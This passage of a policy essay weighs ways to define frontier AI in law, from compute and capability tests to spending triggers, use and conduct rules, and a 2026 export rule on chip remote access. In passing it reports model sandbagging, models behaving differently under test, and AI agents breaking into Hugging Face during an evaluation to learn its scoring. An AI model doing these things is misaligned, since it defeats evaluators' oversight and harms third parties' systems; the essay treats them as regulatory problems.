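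Even a perfect test would come too late for duties that apply before or during training, such as notifying the government of a training run. Some abilities are discovered even later. *Recital 111*, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, acknowledges that a model's full capabilities may be better understood once it is on the market. This is one reason the EU still uses compute as a first approximation.

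Results also depend on how hard the testers try. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task on any one attempt, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure. One who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.95^50), and a determined attacker can keep trying too. Better instructions or tools might raise the 5% itself. A law would therefore have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed, and each choice would affect which models it covers, just as changing a compute threshold would. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend a detailed standard procedure for this reason, at least if developers are to assess themselves. A standard procedure makes scores comparable, but it can still miss what an attacker would find by using other methods.

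Tying legal duties to test scores also changes developers' incentives. Developers normally want high scores to advertise, and the usual worry is that a model has seen the answers in training. If a high score brings audits and delays, a developer has a reason to make its model underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Hobbhahn and colleagues include measures against sandbagging in their proposal.

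If a model can tell a test from ordinary use, it may behave differently in the two, and its score would then describe only its behaviour under test. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 began inside a capability evaluation, and METR's investigators concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked. A regulator therefore can't assume that a model will be passive while it is being tested, though the incident doesn't prove that the agents would have hidden an ability.

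All of these problems make a low score less trustworthy than a high one. A model that breaks into a secure network during a test has shown that it can. If it fails, the tester may not have tried hard enough, or the developer or the model may have hidden some of the model's ability. Capability tests are therefore better evidence for covering a model under a law than for exempting it. The EU also lets developers use them to rebut its compute presumption, and those who do should have to meet a demanding standard of proof.

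### A trigger based on harm

A law could also apply to AI based on the harm it might cause, rather than its abilities. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 does this for its strongest power. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

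Defining AI by the harm it could cause has advantages. The public cares about deaths and damage, and only indirectly about how many operations were used to train a model. A harm test doesn't go out of date when training methods improve, and in principle it could apply equally to a chatbot, a small distilled model and a narrow biological model. It also makes it harder for officials to shut down a company they dislike.

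But people disagree about which harms should count. CSIS found that the US bills it compared all set high thresholds for casualties or economic damage, while the EU also counts disrupted infrastructure, rights violations and environmental harm. A model that helped a government track its critics might cause very serious harm under the EU's definition without killing anyone or causing a billion dollars in damage.

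The draft also relies on a definition of AI, since it still sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A legislature could drop that threshold and let a court block any model that met the harm test, but people would then dispute the meaning of "imminent" and "foreseeable" instead of "frontier". *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026), a short comment by a technology adviser, predicted that the bill's fate would depend on such details, including the meaning of "imminent" and the burden of proof.

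Suppose a developer is about to publish the parameters of a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Anyone who wanted to misuse it would need perhaps eight months to buy equipment and practise. But no one can recall the copies once the parameters are public, so a court order would have to come before then to do any good. The risk is therefore imminent if a judge considers how soon the chance to prevent the harm will end, but not if the judge considers how soon people would be harmed.

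"Foreseeable" leaves a similar gap. Suppose experts put the chance of an attack at 2% and expect 5,000 deaths if it happens. That is 100 deaths on average, twice the threshold, yet the most likely outcome by far is that nobody dies. One judge might call this a foreseeable risk of mass death and another might call it speculation.

Anthropic's earlier wording was broader. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework published in June 2026, proposed that the government should be able to block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". "Significant" concerns how likely or serious a harm is, whereas "imminent" ordinarily concerns how soon it will come. The pathogen model could therefore meet the June standard but fail the later one. According to Quartz (2026), the framework also listed AI-accelerated AI development among its four catastrophic risks. This is not among the three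 causes of harm that Stanciuc reports for the blocking power.

The draft's critics also attacked the procedure around the harm test. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to either. The judge would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now.

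In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the figures of 50 people and $1 billion came straight from California law, that they didn't absolve companies of liability, and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the burden of proof mustn't be so high that the power is never used. He wanted courts to act on AI models as quickly as they can act on urgent workplace or chemical dangers.

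Mowshowitz replied that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, and that US workplace-safety law already lets the government get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. The workplace comparison is also weak because danger from an AI model is usually harder to prove. An inspector who finds workers in a deep trench with unsupported walls can see the danger and photograph it. With an AI model, the evidence that harm is coming will usually be a capability test, which involves uncertainty about effort and concealment. Under Anthropic's draft, that uncertainty would count against the government, because it would have to persuade the court.

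The break-in at Hugging Face shows how high the thresholds are, since it came nowhere near 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. To block the model afterwards, the department would have had to show that something far worse was about to happen. Mowshowitz thinks complaints that the thresholds are too high were just as valid before the break-in, but that the balance of power has since changed and critics can now point to concrete examples.

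Even with lower figures, a harm test suits some duties much better than others. A court can use it to decide when to stop a particular model, but a developer can't use it to decide in advance whether to test, secure or report on its models, because nobody knows which models are dangerous until they have been tested. Those routine duties need a trigger that a company can check before it knows whether a model is dangerous.

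## Can the law regulate the company instead of the model?

Spending on AI research could trigger routine duties, since a company knows what it spends without testing any model. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose this in their 2025 paper on entity-based regulation. They would apply frontier rules to the largest developers, and they count five to ten of these in the United States. The rules would cover everything those companies do, whichever models they build.

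### The argument for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan base part of their case for regulating companies on the difficulty of counting training compute, but they also think the model is the wrong unit to regulate. Developers often make a model by fine-tuning an old one, combining several, or connecting one to other software. A law that requires a report on every new model must therefore define how much change makes a model new. If small changes count, developers will file reports constantly, but if only large ones count, a developer can improve a model in many small steps and never file. A single product may also run hundreds of small models at once, each under the compute threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume such a system is safer than one large model.

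A legislature could name dangerous properties instead. But those properties would probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and developers might avoid looking for anything that could bring them under the law.

They are also wary of regulating how people use AI. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans or insurance. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Such rules burden far more companies than rules on developers do. They also do little about a model that deceives its users, who can rarely detect a fault that arose in training.

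Many of the risks that concern Ball and Ramakrishnan arise inside the developer, before it releases anything. A foreign government might steal an algorithmic secret and build powerful models of its own. An employee might sabotage a safety-critical system. The developer might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, or to help train the next model, which could then inherit its faults. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a regulator who examined each model separately could approve both a very capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it.

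Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks rather than drug companies. US regulators approve drugs one at a time, which works because a drug takes years to develop and rarely becomes riskier once it is on the market. Financial products change quickly, and a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, which is why much of financial regulation applies to the institution.

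Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They say legislators could change the amount or count only spending on compute. A covered developer might have to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any system it was training, storing or running, so nobody would have to decide whether a system was a new model.

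Someone would still have to decide which research is "covered". The sample wording refers to advanced models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning comparable to typical human cognition. That is close to a definition of AGI, so a spending trigger doesn't remove the disputed definition, but it limits the dispute to companies whose spending is near the line or whose research is hard to classify. A company that spends $20 billion a year on chatbots is covered under any reasonable reading. A carmaker that spends $1.5 billion on self-driving software, including $700 million on a model that also holds conversations and plans journeys, could argue for years about whether it is covered.

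### Company size in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

Existing laws use company size more cautiously. SB 53 applies its $500 million revenue test only to developers that have already crossed its compute threshold. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, would do much the same with two size tiers. It uses SB 53's figure of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, then adds up the revenue and AI spending of the developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

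| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
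| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether its precautions are adequate |

The large tier's spending figure averages about $333 million a year, a third of what Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, says it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

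Both SB 53 and the bill use company size only to exempt smaller developers from some duties, not to cover a large developer's other models. The bill wouldn't require a transparency report for the Claude models below the compute threshold either, however much Anthropic spends. A pure spending trigger would cover the company and all its models. It would also have covered OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face, without anyone needing to know how much compute had gone into the model. But OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if the law also used a wider definition of an incident, such as the bill's, which counts any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt.

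Another weakness is that the bill's upper tiers require both revenue and spending. A laboratory that raised $4 billion and spent all of it on research before it had anything to sell would stay out of the large tier, and out of SB 53's heavier duties, because it had no revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover it. The bill also lets a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds but not lower them, even though it directs the official to consider improvements in algorithms, which would ordinarily be a reason to lower a compute threshold.

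The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The ban applies to AI developers in general, but the bill's definition of catastrophic risk mentions only frontier models. It is therefore unclear how far a state could still regulate a small company whose model falls below the federal threshold.

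The bill's prospects are poor in this Congress. Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It was referred to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to Law360's *Blue Congress, Red Regulators*. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

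### Ways around a company trigger

The obvious way to avoid a spending threshold is to divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways of treating connected companies as one. They add that an attempt to cheat would be easy to notice because so few companies work at the frontier.

That answer depends on careful drafting. SB 53 defines an affiliate as anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another person, in the text that CounselStack reproduces. The FRONTIER Act's definition requires the control to run "through an intermediary". Read literally, it leaves out the simplest case, a parent company that owns an AI laboratory directly. A company's lawyers would certainly notice the gap, though a court would probably look for a more sensible reading and Congress could easily fix the wording.

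Spin-offs are harder to deal with. If a company hands its research division to its shareholders as a separate business, neither company controls the other, so the law stops adding their figures together. The bill doesn't specify whether the new business inherits the old one's three years of spending. It also defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, so a company that only bought a finished model might owe no reports on it.

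Whether a joint venture passes the spending test for the large tier can depend on who pays for the work. If three companies each put $400 million into a jointly owned laboratory, the laboratory has spent $1.2 billion and passes. If each company instead pays a cloud provider directly for its share of the work, none of them reaches the $1 billion threshold unless one controls another, and the bill doesn't define control.

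For foreign developers, enforcement is a bigger problem than definition. The bill applies to any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which should include a Chinese company with American customers. But if the company has no staff or property in the United States, the government will struggle to collect a penalty. Open-weight developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, so an American can run a model without dealing with its developer. An order against the company would not affect copies already downloaded.

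A small company that distils a large company's model may not need to evade the thresholds, since its compute and spending can both be far below them. The bill deals with distillation only in its emergency powers. If the Commerce Secretary suspends a model, the order also applies to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. A start-up that had collected the outputs independently would probably be free to continue.

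Ball and Ramakrishnan concede much of this objection. They say that regulating the largest developers may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, but that it would still be necessary because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own. They admit they have no very good answer for the rest. Strict controls on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They put more faith in strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, partly by using frontier models.

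The concession matters more now than it did in 2025. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold every 30 months, a model that costs $500 million to train today will cost $50 million by mid-2029, even if chips get no cheaper. A spending trigger would therefore give regulators a few years' warning of what smaller companies will be able to build, and less where distillation works well. A law on large developers could also limit distillation by requiring them to detect and stop customers who collect outputs in bulk.

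### The Oversight Council's experiment

Financial regulators have tried both company-first and activity-first approaches under the same statute, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the Treasury Secretary chairs and whose members include the heads of the main financial regulators. The Council can designate a non-bank company, such as an insurer, as systemically important if it finds that the company's financial distress, or its size and mix of activities, could threaten the stability of the US financial system. Designation requires a two-thirds vote that includes the chair's. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company and sets standards for its safety.

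Under guidance issued in 2012, the Council looked first at companies with at least $50 billion in assets that also met one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt. It designated the insurer AIG and the lender GE Capital in July 2013, the insurer Prudential that September, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014.

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 federal judge Rosemary Collyer overturned its designation. The Council had said in its guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but in MetLife's case it had assumed the distress and considered only the consequences. It had also refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The Trump administration dropped the government's appeal in January 2018.

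The other three companies persuaded the Council to release them. GE Capital lost its designation in June 2016 after selling most of its business, AIG lost its designation in 2017, and Prudential did in 2018. Defenders of designation could reasonably count GE Capital as a success, since it got out of supervision by becoming less dangerous, which the law was meant to encourage.

In December 2019 the Council unanimously adopted guidance under which it would first look for risky products and practices across the whole market and ask existing regulators to deal with them, according to regreport.info's *Guidance ‘transforms’ non-bank designation process with cost-benefit analysis, more* (2019). It would consider designating a company only if that failed and the expected benefits justified the costs. The Biden administration's Council removed these conditions in November 2023. In March 2026 the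 Council proposed to restore most of them, in a notice in the Federal Register (2026). It was still working on the final version in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). An account of its September meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), mentions votes on the budget and the minutes but none on the guidance.

The Council placed four companies under the Federal Reserve's supervision under its company-first guidance of 2012, one of them unlawfully in the judge's view. It has added none under the activities-first guidance of 2019 or the guidance of 2023. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of government inspectors general, found that the Council's designations committee never met between December 2019 and July 2024, although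 its charter required quarterly meetings. The Council explained that it had selected no company for designation and that other committees were monitoring risks.

Supporters of putting activities first don't regard the lack of designated companies as a failure, because they meant designation to be rare. The 2019 guidance argued that existing regulators usually know more about a company and its products, and that supervising one company distorts competition. Critics of designation had complained that rivals could keep selling the same products without the added costs, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). The fund industry's trade body, ICI, welcomed the 2026 proposal in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework*, saying that it had long favoured this approach.

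Critics think the conditions made designation nearly impossible. Janet Yellen, who chaired the Council as Treasury Secretary, said in 2023 that the 2019 guidance had created inappropriate hurdles. Her Council argued that dropping the priority for activities would let it respond to a threat wherever it came from. The law firm Debevoise agrees that the conditions matter. Its *Back to the Future* (2026) describes the latest proposal as lengthening and narrowing the path to designation.

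The guidance can't be the whole explanation, because the Council designated no companies between 2015 and 2019, when the 2012 guidance still applied, or after November 2023. The MetLife ruling had shown that a designation might not survive in court, and the political leadership kept changing. The Council took 17 months to designate MetLife after telling the company it was in the final stage of review, and the Biden administration had only 14 months left when it changed the guidance.

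The record is therefore weak evidence against regulating companies, but stronger evidence against making officials choose them one at a time. Dodd-Frank covered banks automatically once they had $50 billion in assets, a threshold Congress raised to $250 billion in 2018. The original threshold covered a few dozen banks, and no official had to prove that any of them was dangerous. The thresholds in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute and in the FRONTIER Act would also apply automatically.

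The lack of designations is also weak evidence of how well activity rules work, since the activities-first approach acts through other agencies and was never likely to produce many designations. In finance, the Council can pass a concern to an agency that already supervises the product, although the agency may decline its recommendations. No federal agency yet has comparable authority over the training of AI models, so Congress would have to create or choose one and define which activities it covers. The Council has had trouble with such definitions too. Its 2026 proposal removes "destabilizing activities" from the list of weaknesses it looks for, because it considers the term poorly defined and circular.

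## What would it mean to regulate activities directly?

Regulating AI by activity can mean two things. Use rules would govern how businesses use AI in a particular sector, such as hiring, lending or medicine. For example, a bank that turned down a loan with the help of software would owe the applicant an explanation, whatever the software was. Conduct rules would govern what people do when they make and run AI, such as training a model, publishing its parameters or letting it log in to other companies' systems. They would apply even if nobody used the model to make a decision about a customer. The Oversight Council's activities-first guidance dealt with products and practices across financial markets, so it was closer to use rules.

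### Rules on uses

The futures industry has argued that regulators would not need to define AI if they regulated its uses. In January 2024 the CFTC asked for comments on AI in the derivatives markets, and the Futures Industry Association responded in a letter that the exchange operators CME and ICE joined. FinanceFeeds' *FIA urges CFTC to regulate use cases rather than AI itself* quotes the association's warning that rules on AI as a technology "would likely necessitate a definition of AI", which it expected to be very hard to write. The association wanted the CFTC to look at each use and start with existing rules. For example, firms must already keep records, and they must still do so if they use an AI model for the task.

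The association's members had an obvious interest in avoiding new rules, but the argument works for a lot of misconduct in trading. Spoofing, for example, means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, usually to mislead other traders about demand. It is illegal in US futures markets whether a person or a program places the orders, so a court doesn't have to decide whether the program counts as AI, but it does have to find an intention. If a trading model learned the tactic on its own and nobody at the firm knew, a prosecutor would have trouble showing whose intention it was, and the difference between AI and simpler software would matter.

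Regulating uses has other advantages. The harm falls on someone who can complain about it, a regulator often already supervises the business, and the regulated event, such as a refused mortgage, is easy to recognize. The same duties can apply whether a 20-year-old scoring formula or the newest language model produced the refusal.

The EU's AI Act began as a law of this kind. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield notes that the original 2021 proposal was modeled on product-safety law, and that legislators revised it at the last minute after ChatGPT came out. Annex III of the Act still lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, border control and essential services such as credit. A company that sells software for sorting job applications has to manage its risks, keep records and make human oversight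 possible, whatever the model's size.

The list didn't remove the need for definitions. The Act covers only "AI systems", and the Commission had to issue guidelines in 2025 on which software qualifies. The Act also exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, which aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, never came into force. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). Its replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift of focus from the technology to its results. The new law is also narrower than the old one, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A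 view from DC*.

Colorado's SB 26-189 applies to "automated decision-making technology", which processes personal data and produces outputs that make, guide or assist a decision about someone. The decisions covered include those on jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. According to 葉 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a company has 30 days after a decision goes against someone to explain the decision and the software's part in it, and the person can ask for a human to review it. Crosman (2026) explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct mistakes.

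Even though the main definition no longer used the term "AI", legislators had to exclude calculators, databases, antivirus programs and some language tools. Without those exclusions, a spreadsheet that adds up an applicant's debts might have met the definition, since it processes personal data and assists a decision.

The law's duties also depend on whether the software "materially influences" the decision. In August the state's Attorney General proposed a low and a high version of the test for more than trivial influence. By October the US Chamber of Commerce had objected to a draft rule that presumes material influence and asked the state to narrow it to match the statute (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

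Suppose a landlord receives 200 applications for a flat, has software rank them, and reads only the top 20. The other 180 applicants lost their chance because of the software, even though it rejected nobody, and the statute lists ranking as a kind of influence. If the software instead writes a three-line summary of each application and the landlord reads all 200, its influence depends on what the summaries left out. That is hard to judge, but easier than deciding what "frontier" means, because the evidence is on the landlord's computer and the answer doesn't change when a competitor releases a better model.

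Rules that cover listed uses of AI work less well for harm that arises outside those uses. OpenAI's agents, for example, weren't being used for lending or hiring when they broke into Hugging Face. Hadfield thinks use rules suited older AI because developers built each system for a narrow purpose, inside the products of businesses that regulators already knew. General-purpose models have too many uses to list, and training them on one task can cause faults in unrelated ones. She cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on examples of insecure computer code, and it then suggested that someone unhappy with their spouse hire a hitman. A bank that bought such a model to answer customers' questions would have little chance of finding the fault. Hadfield compares these models to electricity, which governments regulate directly as well as through the products that run on it.

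### Rules on conduct

Conduct rules can apply as soon as danger arises, and each duty can suit the act that triggers it. A developer that publishes a model's parameters has to test the model first, but one that only sells access can cut off a customer who misuses the model, so monitoring may be enough for some risks. Most of the acts in the table happen inside a developer's business, where rules on use don't apply.

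| Act | Why it matters | A duty that fits | What still needs settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Nobody yet knows what it will be able to do | Notify the state and protect the parameters | Whether light fine-tuning counts |
| Using it inside the company | It can do harm before release | Assess the risk and keep logs | Whether a safety test counts as use |
| Publishing its parameters | Nobody can recall the copies | Test it beforehand | Whether sharing with 50 partners is publication |
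| Selling access | Customers may misuse it | Watch for misuse and cut off offenders | Whether a free trial is a sale |
| Giving an agent passwords or keys | It can spend money or change other systems | Limit its permissions and name a responsible person | Which programs are agents |
| Automating AI research | Faults may pass unseen to the next model | Report it, or stay within a cap | What counts as AI research |

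SB 53 already attaches a duty to one of these activities, the internal use of frontier models. Large developers must submit summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally, according to the official summary of the bill in Sidley's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*. But the duty applies only to companies that meet the law's compute and revenue tests, whereas a pure conduct rule would apply to anyone who did the same thing.

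Hadfield's registration proposal, which she first made with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023, would apply when a developer puts a model on a country's market. The developer would first have to tell a national registry how much compute and data it used, what tests it ran and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The developer wouldn't have to meet any safety standard, and the government would keep the information confidential. Hadfield argues that officials need to see what companies are building before they can write good rules for it.

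Under her plan, customers would help enforce the duty to register. A business buying a model, or services based on it, would have to check that the model was registered, just as an employer in the United States has to check that a new employee may legally work there. A foreign developer with no American office would then need to register to win American customers, which would deal with part of the enforcement problem that company-based rules have.

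The proposal still has a compute threshold. Registration would apply only to the most advanced models, and in 2023 its three authors suggested starting just above GPT-4, the largest model then available. They chose that level because the government lacked knowledge of models above it, and they expected the threshold to change. A mistake in the threshold does little harm when the duty is to fill in a form. But a customer who finds that a model isn't registered can't tell whether it is illegal or too small to need registration. To make this clear, the registry would have to list exempt models too, or take registrations from everyone.

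The threshold would matter much more if the government used the registry as Hadfield suggests, suspending a dangerous model's registration so that businesses could no longer buy the model.

### California's proposals

California's recommendations of November 2026, on which Hadfield was one of four expert advisers, go further than registration. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It has also begun to provide for the inspectors this would need. According to the Governor of California, one new law covers independent organisations that assess models and another creates a registry of AI auditors. The recommendations are not yet binding, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety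 Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Baseline standards for everyone would avoid having to identify the frontier, but someone would still have to decide who counts as an AI company. The Governor's announcement uses "AI companies" and "AI developers" interchangeably. A firm that builds a legal chatbot on another company's model is probably an AI company, though it may never have trained a model. A supermarket that trains a small model to predict strawberry sales has developed AI, though few people would call it an AI company.

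The proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement is the clearest case for a conduct rule, because the danger could arise entirely inside one company. A rule on sales would come too late if a model had already designed a successor that nobody understood. A cap also wouldn't depend on how the company's models compared with its rivals' or how much computation went into the first one.

The cap would depend heavily on how self-improvement is defined, however. The announcement describes a model that designs its own successor "without human input", and Singer, Bateman and colleagues similarly describe AI that fully automates AI research and development. Suppose a company's agents choose the experiments, write the code and design the next model, and then a manager clicks "approve" before the main training run. That click is human input, so on a literal reading the cap wouldn't apply, even though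 the manager may understand very little of the design. A definition that covered any help from AI would include every developer whose programmers use a coding assistant.

A cap also has to limit something measurable, such as the computing power that research agents use, the share of decisions that nobody reviews, or the number of successive models that agents may design before a full human review. Each limit would restrict different companies. OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation would have CAISI, the federal testing body, measure recursive self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Until someone has a measure that works, requiring reports would be safer than setting a cap.

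### A sample rule, word by word

A reporting duty could fit in one sentence:

> Anyone who plans to run AI agents that carry out AI research must notify the state first, unless the agents will use less than $1 million of computing in a year.

This rule doesn't mention frontier models, general AI or the size of the company. It would cover a developer whose models all fell below 10^26 FLOP, as long as its research agents used enough computing. But lawyers could dispute the meaning of almost every phrase in it.

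Deciding whom "no one" covers is fairly easy. The duty falls on whoever does the research, so setting up a new company doesn't remove it. If a start-up rents agents from a large developer, both companies arguably run the agents. The drafter should probably place the duty on the start-up, because it sets the task and the developer may not know what its customers' agents are working on.

The verbs "run" and "carry out" need more care. If each launch of an agent required a notice, a busy laboratory might send the state thousands a day, so the rule should require one notice per research programme and an update when the programme changes substantially. "Carry out" should include agents that plan or perform experiments, even if a person approves the results, because otherwise a company could avoid the rule by having a manager approve them. It probably shouldn't include a chatbot that explains a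 paper to a researcher. Drafters can settle these points with examples, which inspectors can compare with the company's logs.

A rule that uses the term "AI agents" would again need the definition that the futures industry hoped to avoid. Engineers have long used simple scripts that try 500 settings for a training run and keep the best one. Such a script acts without supervision and improves an AI model, but nobody is worried about it. The drafter could limit the rule to systems that choose their own next steps and write or change code, and exclude ordinary search scripts by name, much as Colorado excluded calculators.

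"AI research" is the hardest phrase to define. It clearly covers agents that look for better training methods, but it is unclear whether it covers agents that fix bugs in training software, design chips, clean data or prove theorems that later turn out to be useful. A drafter could define it by its result, as work meant to change how a model is built or trained, but that would also cover a hospital whose agents adjust a model for reading X-rays. It would be better to rely on the exemption to exclude the hospital than to narrow the phrase to "research on frontier models", which would put the disputed word "frontier" back into the rule.

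If an agent cost $20 an hour to run, a price invented for illustration, a laboratory running 200 agents day and night would spend about $35 million a year and would have to notify the state. A hospital running five agents for 2,000 hours each would spend $200,000 and would be exempt. Both could tell from their bills whether they had to notify. The law would have to add up spending by affiliates and say how to value computing on a company's own chips, but accountants routinely handle such problems.

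This exemption is a kind of compute threshold, but unlike existing thresholds, it counts the computing that agents use while they work. It would also go out of date as methods improved, so someone would have to lower the figure periodically.

The dollar figure is the easiest part of the sentence to settle, because any reasonable number will do for a light duty and a company can tell whether it exceeds that number. The verbs are the next easiest, because courts can apply them as they apply "sell" or "employ", by looking at what somebody did. "AI agents" and "AI research" will be harder to define, but still easier than "frontier", because their meaning doesn't depend on what the leading companies released last month. A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be easier to apply than any of these phrases, but in 2026 it often gave the wrong answer.

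### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States has a new rule of this type for advanced chips. The government has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in overseas data centres because export controls did not cover remote access. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export controls, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

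The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, avoids the problem with the verb by applying to shipping or transferring the chips, which the bureau already controlled. It does not fully reverse the old position. A company now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data centre that takes on such customers after buying its chips may need a licence.

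The rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mostly depends on chips, customers and computing power, so nobody has to decide whether a customer is building a frontier model. The official text replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout, as an executive order requires. That wording would have caused years of litigation if the rule had applied only to superintelligent systems, but here it hardly matters.

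The bureau did have to define "significant". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An NVIDIA H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s, according to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers*.

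For 16-bit arithmetic, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second. A data centre running at an assumed 40% of that speed would perform about 10^25 operations in a year. A customer using all of it would need about a year to reach the EU's threshold for models and more than ten years to reach California's. The rule is strict by that standard, though it also aims to stop companies from running advanced models, which takes less computing power than training them.

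The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, so whether a customer exceeds it can depend on whether its sites count as linked. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in each of three cities, each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, well below the limit, but together they provide 19 million. Data centres are linked if they form a network that shares resources, balances work and copies data as a unified whole. Three sites that only exchange files once a night might not qualify, although they could still do useful work for the same customer. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important subjects in the industry's comments, due by 19 January 2027.

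The exemption still depends on the kind of AI being used. The rule leaves out "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products in an online shop, because the bureau thinks they pose less of a threat to national security. According to TechPowerUp, anything that generates text, images, video or code doesn't qualify for the exemption. Many shops could now use a language model to recommend a coat and write a sentence about why it suits the customer, and generating that sentence might disqualify them.

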